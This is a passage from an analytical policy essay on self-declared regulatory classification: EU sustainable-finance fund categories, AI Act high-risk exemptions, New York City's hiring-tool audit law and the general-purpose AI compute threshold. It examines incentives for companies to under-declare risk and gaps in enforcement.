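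Some funds will fail the criteria and others will leave because the paperwork is no longer worth it, so a sharp fall in the number of classified funds would not show that all the missing ones had been greenwashing.

### Fossil fuel expansion in the transition category

The hardest argument was over companies still opening new oil and gas fields. The Commission proposed excluding them from the transition category. The Council and the Parliament's economic committee wanted to admit some of them.

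Eurosif (2026) described the committee's conditions in September. A company with expansion plans could qualify if at least 20% of its capital spending went to activities that meet the Taxonomy's criteria, and if it had a plan to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys. The plan would not have to cover emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells, which make up most of an oil company's total. Unlike the Council, the committee would also require the company to spend more on Taxonomy-aligned activities than on fossil fuel expansion, and to phase out any use of coal for power.

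The first safeguard can determine whether a company qualifies. Suppose an oil company spends €10 billion a year: €2 billion on wind farms that meet the Taxonomy, €3 billion on new fields and €5 billion on maintaining old ones. It passes the 20% test but fails the committee's extra condition, because the new fields get more money than the wind farms.

Environmental groups objected to both versions. In June, EUbusiness' *EU governments bow to fossil fuel interests in sustainable finance rulebook* (2026) complained that the member states were abandoning science as the benchmark for a credible transition. In September, EUbusiness' *ECON committee backs smaller SFDR scope and opens transition category* (2026), a press item sponsored by WWF, criticised the committee's text. Eurosif, whose criticism was more technical, thought the test had become too complicated and still might not show that a company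 was changing. It wanted eligibility to depend on the company's whole strategy and spending.

The case for admitting these companies is that a transition category has to include businesses that are not yet clean. The Council complained that the old definition of sustainable investment placed "undue constraints" on investment in companies that were changing. If funds can buy only companies that have already stopped expanding, they will have little invested in the companies whose decisions matter most.

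Under the final deal, a fossil fuel company must have a dated strategy for cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, put 20% of its capital spending into Taxonomy-aligned activities and raise that share over time. The Paris condition looks stronger than the committee's requirement for a plan covering only part of the company's emissions. Anadolu Ajansı does not list the committee's spending comparison or coal phase-out among the conditions. If the published text also lacks them, the oil company in the example could enter a transition fund, provided its strategy counted as Paris-aligned. The critics have the better argument on labelling, because a saver who buys a "transition" fund is unlikely to expect one of its companies to spend more on new oil fields than on clean energy. Article 8 went wrong in the same way, with buyers misunderstanding what the class permitted.

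### Professional investors

Alternative investment funds, such as private equity and property funds, will be able to ignore the category rules if they sell only to professional investors. The Commission did not propose this exemption, but the Council and the Parliament's committee supported it.

Professional investors can ask their own questions and negotiate their own terms. Spaans and colleagues' finding that institutional investors did not respond to the SFDR classes gives this argument some support. But Linklaters' *EU SFDR 2.0 moves one step closer to trilogues* warns that individually negotiated arrangements have costs and could make funds harder to compare. Eurosif regretted the exemption for similar reasons, and asked that exempt funds at least be barred from using sustainability terms in their names and marketing, as the committee had proposed. Travers Smith notes that some naming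 and disclosure rules would still apply to these funds under the Council's version. Such rules matter more than the exemption itself, because an exempt fund misleads nobody unless it makes green claims. If it still called itself sustainable, it would bring back the old problem in a part of the market with less public scrutiny.

### What managers gain and what buyers may lose

The reform matters to the industry mainly because of cost. Managers will no longer have to report firm-wide on the harmful effects of their investments, which the Commission expected to save €56 million a year, a quarter of all SFDR disclosure costs. The Commission also expected product disclosure costs to fall by more than half, although it could not collect enough data on the cost of setting up the new categories. The Irish finance minister, Simon Harris, promised in Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on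 new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) that clearer categories would make products "more trustworthy and easier to design and sell".

Eurosif disputes the first half of that promise. In September it objected that neither the Council nor the committee had required products in the sustainable category to pass a general "do no significant harm" test or written criteria for funds with social aims. The Council's reply, in effect, is that each category's criteria still reflect the idea of avoiding harm. A list of excluded industries is much easier to enforce than the old test, which had no threshold, but it will miss serious harm that companies do outside those industries.

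Renew Europe says ordinary buyers should get a two-page document instead of the long templates. The short, colour-coded format in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues moved far more money than the standard one, so a simpler presentation may well help. It is less clear that buyers will understand the names. The Commission had planned in its impact assessment to leave the names until later, but it wrote "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics" into the proposal while still planning further consumer testing. If the tests show that savers take "ESG basics" for a mark of quality, changing the name will require another amendment to the law.

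## AI providers who decide that their system is not high-risk

The AI Act sets criteria before providers have to declare a risk category, as the UK did for its fund labels. A provider whose system has one of the listed sensitive uses can declare it not high-risk only if it meets one of four conditions. All four depend on the system's intended purpose, which is a weakness because the provider writes the description of that purpose itself.

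Earlier versions of the law were stricter. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The European Parliament's 2023 version allowed an exemption, but the provider had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. The final law left the decision with the provider and dropped the notification requirement.

### From the list to the exemption

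The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for companies, starts with the questions of whether the product is an AI system and what purpose the provider has specified for it. Some ordinary software falls outside the law because it is not an AI system.

The provider then compares the system's purpose with Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. A system can be used in one of these areas without being high-risk. For example, software that plans a school's timetable is used in education, but timetabling is not among the listed uses, which are deciding on admission, assessing what students have learned or what level suits them, and detecting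 cheating in exams.

If the use is on the list, the provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3). This covers a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system is intended to do at least one of four things. The examples come from the Act's preamble.

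- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. A program that flags a teacher's unusual grades would qualify.
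- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or economic situation.

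The profiling rule gives the provider less control than the four conditions do, because it covers any listed system that "performs" profiling, whereas the conditions cover what a system is "intended" to do. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving a scoring function out of the product description, but an authority would have to examine the software as well as the paperwork to discover the omission.

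### One recruitment tool, two descriptions

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications. In one version, its stated purpose is to extract each applicant's qualifications and work history and list them in a standard table in order of arrival. In the other, it sorts the table by how well each applicant's experience fits the job.

| Question | Table in order of arrival | Table sorted by fit |
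|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it infers facts from free text | Yes |
| Is the use on the list? | Yes, it analyses job applications | Yes |
| Does it profile people? | No, it copies facts without judging the applicant | Yes, it evaluates how suitable each applicant is |
| Does it meet a condition? | Yes, it performs a narrow procedural task | Irrelevant, because profiling overrides the conditions |
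| Class | Not high-risk | High-risk |

A provider can fairly safely decide that the unsorted table is not high-risk. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Sorting the table takes only a few more lines of code, but the provider must then set up risk management, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight.

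A smaller change is harder to judge. Suppose the unsorted table shows a red mark beside applicants without a driving licence the job requires. The provider can argue that the mark records a fact, as a clerk would. A critic can reply that recruiters will skip the marked applications, so the mark filters applicants and influences who gets an interview. Two honest providers could disagree. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) warns companies to look again if they have ruled a system out because it "only ranks, filters, or prepares inputs" for a human decision.

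The company might also try selling the extraction and the sorting as separate products. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as Freshfields reads them, a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A module whose output is used in a ranking would therefore be hard to exempt. The same approach applies to AI agents that carry out a task together.

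Customers can change the purpose too. An employer who buys the unsorted table and reconfigures it to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, requires the original provider to give the employer documentation and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in the manual. The employer must then meet the duties without the original provider's help.

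### Written reasons, registration and reclassification

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale and give it to any national authority that asks for it, but no authority has to read it. The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those for police, migration and border uses are in a closed section.

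If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. Under this procedure, the provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

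A provider who made an honest mistake can therefore correct it before facing a fine, which is fair when the conditions are open to interpretation. But a provider who deliberately declared too low a risk category will also claim to have made a mistake. The written assessment gives the authority some reasoning to test, but if it is plausible, it is also the provider's best evidence of good faith.

The 2026 amendment divides these cases between supervisors. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. The AI Office therefore supervises a recruitment tool that a model developer builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on another company's model. The two supervisors could interpret the four conditions differently, which would give companies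 the same problem that Swedish, Danish and Hungarian fund rules created for fund managers.

The AI Office and national authorities also have different powers. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. National authorities rely on the Act's main list of fines, which covers the duties of providers of high-risk systems but not the duty to register an exempted system. Each member state's own law has to set the penalty for failing to register.

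### The dispute over registration

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but not to announce that they had made one.

The European Union kept registration in the final law but removed two of the nine items in each entry: a short summary of the provider's reasons for treating the system as not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The entry still includes the provider's name, the system's name and status, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on.

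The argument for dropping registration is that it burdens providers whose systems, if they have judged them correctly, pose no significant risk. The argument for keeping it is that authorities can request an assessment only for systems they know exist. Without the register, they would depend largely on complaints, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. Legislators wanted simpler and more proportionate entries, but they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

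According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC objected that the compromise negotiators reached in May 2026 weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. They were judging the whole package, so their reactions do not show how much any of them cared about registration.

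Cutting the summary of reasons harms the public more than it helps providers, who have already written the full assessment and could summarise it in a few lines with almost no extra work. The entry for the unsorted table might now read "extracts information from job applications" and "narrow procedural task". Under the old list, the provider would also have had to explain why the extraction does not affect who gets an interview, and a trade union or a rival could have tested that explanation. Now only the authorities can obtain the reasoning. The missing country list also inconveniences the authorities, because an official in Lisbon cannot tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system in Portugal.

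Even a full register would mainly have exposed the more candid firms to questions, because a provider who decides that its system falls outside the Annex III list altogether never appears in the register.

### Safety components and the provider's stated purpose

Stated purpose also matters for regulated products, where an AI system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the preamble, the provider determines this purpose. A system used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, user assistance or quality control does not count as a safety component.

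The law also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the provider describes it. Without this test, under-declaration would be easy. For example, a company that makes an AI controller for gas boilers could describe it as a way to save fuel. But if a fault in the controller could fill a home with carbon monoxide, the controller is a safety component.

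The failure test plays the same role for products as the profiling rule does for the Annex III uses, and it may be easier to apply. Engineers can simulate a fault and observe the result, whereas deciding whether software "evaluates" a job applicant more often requires interpretation.

The amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. This should reduce one source of honest error, because machinery manufacturers will no longer have to apply two sets of duties with different definitions of a safety component.

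### New dates and old systems

The amendment delays the high-risk rules for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The later dates also apply to the exemption.

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it. One lawful sale of a model before that date also exempts later copies with the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

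So a company that launches its recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without taking on the high-risk duties. Fund managers had no such option for their existing funds in March 2021. Software rarely stays the same for long, so the company will soon have to judge whether an update is a "significant" change. It makes that classification itself too, and has the same reason to choose the answer that brings fewer duties. The AI register will therefore have few entries at first, and a low count of exempted systems in 2028 will be a poor guide to how many are in use.

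### Guidelines still in draft

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It released a draft on 19 May, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The draft has three parts, on general principles, regulated products and the Annex III uses. The consultation was due to end on 23 June but stayed open until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

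If the Commission keeps to that plan, providers will have about 11 months with the final guidelines before the Annex III rules apply. Fund managers, by contrast, had to choose a class almost 22 months before the detailed disclosure rules took effect.

The guidelines will not settle every dispute. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. Fund managers were in the same position when the Commission answered their questions about Article 9. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines anyway, because the Act requires them to use the guidelines when they review an exemption.

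The Commission also has a stronger power, which is to amend the four conditions through secondary legislation. It can add or change conditions if reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Parliament or the member states can block such a change, normally within three months. The Commission could therefore close a loophole faster than it could repair the SFDR's definition of sustainable investment, which has taken a full rewrite of the law. But it needs evidence that the exemption is causing harm, and the shortened register entries will provide less of that evidence.

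### How hard honest classification is

The earliest figures on classification come from appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI. In March 2023 it published its classification of 106 AI systems used in businesses. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could thus be anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% across the market. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because appliedAI was applying a draft of the law, before legislators had agreed on the four conditions.

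Schnitzer and colleagues' web tool put the final text of the law into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The questions were whether the law covered the system, whether the use was banned, whether product law or Annex III applied, whether any of the four conditions held and whether the system profiled people. Ten of the eleven employees the researchers observed answered a follow-up questionnaire, and only half of them agreed that they felt confident using the tool on their own.

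Some of their difficulties began with the first question, which was whether their software was an "AI system" at all. People whose system had a clear purpose and setting were more confident than those whose system had many functions or was still in development. This is a problem for classification by intended purpose, since products built on general-purpose models often have many functions.

When the tool asked about banned practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended use. This often led to a wrong answer, presumably one that was too strict. Honest confusion can therefore produce over-declaration as well as under-declaration. If authorities find that nearly all errors favour a lower class, which is cheaper for the provider, confusion alone will be a poor explanation.

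The 67 employees who used the tool alone opened definitions and worked examples most often. Only six opened an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available above any other kind of help in the questionnaire. References to the wording of the law were the least useful support. This suggests that the examples in the Commission's guidelines may help providers more than the explanations of legal terms.

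The study is weaker evidence on the Article 6(3) exemption because none of the eleven observed systems concerned hiring, education or credit. One controlled building ventilation, and another monitored video from trains for fights. Participants also had the most trouble with product law, which a recruitment software company would rarely have to consider. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues (2024) examined whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately, but it used a draft of the Act.

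### When under-declaring pays

A provider who thinks only about money can compare two amounts. One is the saving *S* from avoiding the high-risk duties. The other is the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection *p* multiplied by the penalty *F*. Under-declaring pays when

*S* > *p* × *F*, or equivalently when *p* < *S* / *F*.

For example, if *S* is €150,000 and *F* is €1.5 million, the break-even probability of detection is 150,000 / 1,500,000, or 10%. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €75,000, so the provider gains €75,000 on average by under-declaring. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is €300,000 and the provider loses €150,000 on average.

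The illustrative penalty of €1.5 million is the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €50 million (3% of turnover). The maximum fine and the break-even point both vary greatly with company size. The table keeps the saving at €150,000.

| Company | Highest fine | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, turnover €10 million | €300,000 | 50% |
| Medium-sized firm, turnover €50 million | €1.5 million | 10% |
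| Mid-cap, turnover €100 million, before the 2026 amendment | €15 million | 1% |
| Mid-cap, turnover €100 million, after the amendment | €3 million | 5% |
| Large company, turnover €1 billion | €30 million | 0.5% |

The amendment extended the lower maximum fine for small firms to mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, as the two mid-cap rows show. This change has attracted less notice than the dispute over registration. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million, so detection has to be five times as likely to have the same deterrent effect.

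Authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and a provider who complies after an order may pay nothing unless the authority can show that the misclassification was deliberate. If it can show this in one case out of four, the expected penalty falls to a quarter, and the break-even probability of detection in the original illustration rises from 10% to 40%. No authority is likely to detect 40% of misclassified systems, so for a medium-sized firm the difficulty of proving intent could matter more than the size of the fine.

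A product may stay on sale for years, and the chance of detection grows over that time. If it is 2% each year, it is about 9.6% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵). Deterrence also depends on whether anyone checks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that campaigners asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify providers' self-declarations, but their letter was about the most powerful general-purpose models.

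### What the real saving might be

Published estimates of compliance costs vary so widely that they can support very different conclusions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs for certain high-risk systems. DIGITALEUROPE cites Commission figures of up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

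With a penalty of €1.5 million, the break-even probability is between 1.6% and 2.7% under the lower estimates. Under the higher estimate, it is 21% if the firm avoids only the initial cost. If the firm also avoids four years of running costs, it saves €919,000 in total, and the break-even probability rises to 61%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the quality management system, a set of internal procedures that the Act requires and that was already in dispute in 2021. A maker of medical devices already has one and would save little by under-declaring. A start-up that sells recruitment software may have to build one from nothing, and it also faces the lowest maximum fine. Small, young companies selling for the Annex III uses are therefore likely to be the most tempted to under-declare, and an authority is also least likely to have heard of them.

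### Liability, buyers and other omissions

The sum includes only fines. An authority that reclassifies a system also orders the provider to comply, which may mean reconstructing records of training data from years earlier or redesigning a product that customers already use. If the provider cannot comply in time, it may have to withdraw the product. For a company with one product, withdrawal could be a greater threat than the fine.

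Liability adds to the provider's risk, but how much depends on the type of harm. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let courts presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data. This should worry the maker of the boiler controller, but someone who lost a job opportunity could not claim under these rules. That person would more likely sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer might then try to recover the money from the software company.

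Mills notes that companies using AI cannot pass their compliance risk to the vendor. Employers therefore have a reason to ask questions before they buy. A careful purchasing department could ask to see the written assessment, and a provider may fear losing a large customer more than a fine that might never come. But some buyers avoid duties of their own if the tool is not high-risk and will want the assessment only for their files. A provider can satisfy them with a document that an authority would reject.

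The formula also assumes that a provider knows the right answer and calculates whether to give it. Many providers will instead read an unclear condition in the way that costs them less and sincerely believe that reading, as the company that put a red mark beside some applicants might. Higher fines do little to influence providers who do not expect to be found wrong. Clear examples would do more, as would an authority that asks for some assessments early.

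## Employers who decide whether New York City's hiring law covers them

Since July 2023, New York City employers have decided for themselves whether their hiring software is covered by Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain hiring software. The EU's high-risk class depends on a similar decision but lacks New York's track record. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe Local Law 144 as the world's first law to mandate bias audits for commercial products.

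The city enacted the law in late 2021 and made its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection responsible for writing the detailed rules and enforcing them. The department consulted twice, published its final rules in April 2023 and, as CIO Dive reported, set enforcement to begin on 5 July. Employers had about three months with the final rules before they had to comply, so late rules are a weaker excuse for them than for fund managers in 2021.

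### The duties and the definition

The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", defined as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates that they will use the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

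The audit compares groups by their "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In American discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose three employers lease the same scoring tool, interview every applicant and then rank them all, without letting the score overrule anything.

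| Employer | Weight of the tool's score | Weight of the interview | Weight of work history | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | No |
| C | 50% | 50% | None | No, because the score does not outweigh the interview |

Employer C relies on the score more than employer A does, yet only A needs an audit. The weights are also hard to verify, because an interviewer who has seen a low score may mark the applicant down for it. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the definition as a loophole that lets employers properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

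Under the AI Act, a recruitment tool's risk class depends mainly on the purpose its provider states. Whether New York City's law covers a tool depends on how each employer uses it, so the law may protect an applicant at one company but not at another that runs the same software. The law places duties only on employers, even though most of them lease their tools, because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

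### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

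The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5% of the sample) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

The students probably missed some documents. Employers may send the notice by email or post after someone applies, but the students did not apply. They also often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. When Consumer Reports, a consumer group, later emailed employers to check the results, the replies turned up two more audits.

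Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The 23 include both employers with no hiring software and employers that judged their software to be outside the law's definition. Employers that answered the email may also have been more confident of their position than those that did not.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible explanations, and the right-hand column below shows what the law requires under each.

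| The employer's situation | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the definition does not cover it | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It knows the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Probably, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
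| It sends the notice by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents where applicants will struggle to find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The students found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city. That finding alone is compatible with any violation rate from zero to about 95%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the study cannot narrow the range because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them use a tool that meets the law's definition.

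Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using automated hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law may have done some good in these cases by making employers reconsider whether they need the software. It is harder to know whether applicants benefit, since employers do not have to publish figures on bias among human recruiters.

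A few employers publicly explained why they thought the law did not cover them. Some said on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to put a tool outside the law's definition. Another published a full audit below a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

### Why published audits look so good

The published audits may make hiring software in New York look more even-handed than it is. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer removed its audit, for unknown reasons, before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

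Employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results, because plaintiffs could use a low ratio against them in a discrimination case. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 ($1,500 × 365) under the city's law, and a federal discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a biased tool therefore saves more than the auditor's fee by staying silent. Adding a similar saving to the comparison of savings and expected penalties for AI providers would make under-declaration profitable even at a higher chance of detection.

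This makes the declared tools unrepresentative. The published New York audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is because the worst results are missing. Article 8, by contrast, came to look weak because it admitted so many undemanding funds.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

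The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in those two years, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This was partly because calls were handled poorly. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and only three reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline might not have produced many more complaints, since applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that software scored them.

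The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The potential violations are not legal findings, and one company may account for several of them.

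The department took the names of the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had already published audits. Its review therefore covered only employers that had accepted the law or at least acted as if it applied. Since so many of their audits had possible faults, there is little reason to assume that the employers that published no audits were all complying with the law.

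The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

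The claim about evidence is weak because the department had hardly looked beyond the employers that had come forward, and its main source of leads was a hotline that misdirected nine of 12 test calls. The argument about resources is stronger, since an agency with no list of the companies that use hiring software has to approach employers one by one.

Sources also disagree about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. In its reply, the department blamed a shortage of resources rather than a lack of legal power, which supports the Comptroller's reading.

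### A more active department in 2026

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, a national regulator. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

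WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. DLA Piper gives similar advice and adds that companies should analyse how much weight they give each tool's output in practice. An employer that follows this advice will have written reasons for treating a tool as exempt, much like the assessment the AI Act will require, but it will keep them in its own files. Most of the department's initiatives that WilmerHale describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so the department will have to divide its attention between these and hiring software.

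A stricter department could deter employers that know they are in breach, and it has the staff to examine published audits more carefully. Finding employers that publish no audit is a separate task. State lawmakers have drafted bills, described by Fisher Phillips, that would help by letting applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, but applicants would still need to find out that a tool was involved.

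### What a public record of exemption claims would have revealed

Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository for audit reports, so that job seekers would not have to search company websites. The repository would not cover employers that have no audit to file, so the city would also need a public record of exemption claims. Any employer that uses software to score or rank applicants would have to file either an audit or a short entry naming the tool, its vendor and the reason the law does not apply.

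Such a record would have shown how many employers use these tools and consider themselves exempt. Suppose that, of 100 employers, five publish audits, 60 claim an exemption and 35 file nothing. Without the record, the department could not tell the 60 from the 35. If the claims were recorded, it could inspect a random 20 of them. If five of those were wrong, it could estimate that about 15 of the 60 were wrong. It could also prioritize claims that give the most doubtful reasons, such as that the company does not rely "solely" on the tool.

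The department could also compare entries from different employers. If three companies published audits of a ranking tool and 40 others claimed that the same tool never outweighed their other criteria, the department would know where to send its inspectors. A rejected applicant could look up the employer and, for the first time, have something specific to complain about.

If employers had to file for every scoring tool they used, the 35 that filed nothing would still be a mixture of companies without such tools, companies that had never heard of the law and companies hiding what they use. But hidden use would be easier to punish, because an inspector would only have to show that the employer used the tool. At present, the inspector also has to show how much weight it carried in hiring decisions.

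That advantage depends on making the duty to file broader than the duty to audit. The EU's register of exempted systems is narrower because it omits any system that its provider places outside Annex III. A suitable test for New York would be whether the software produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. Wright and colleagues suggest this test, but as a new definition for the whole law rather than for the duty to file alone.

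An exemption entry would contain no impact ratios, so employers would have less to fear from filing one than from publishing an audit. Some employers with biased tools would probably claim exemptions they were not entitled to, but an inspector could then compare their written claims with their hiring records.

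## Declaring a general-purpose AI model above the computing threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation by a computer chip, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The provider calculates the total number of operations and reports it. This numerical threshold replaces the kind of judgement an inspector in New York has to make about how much weight a score carried in a hiring decision.

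As with hiring software, complying with the rules costs less in the lower class. A provider whose model is in the upper class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft and attack. Open-source models in the upper class lose their exemption from some of the ordinary duties.

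### The definition behind the number

Under the legal test, a model belongs in the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers could dispute that wording at length, as fund managers did with "sustainable investment". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training computation is an appealing measure because it combines the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) with the amount of training data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes that it is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

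The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even at 10²⁴.

### Reporting a model before it exists

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know before the model crosses it, because they plan their computing long before they train. The guidelines therefore ask for an estimate before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must still track the total during training and afterwards, since later work on the model can push it over.

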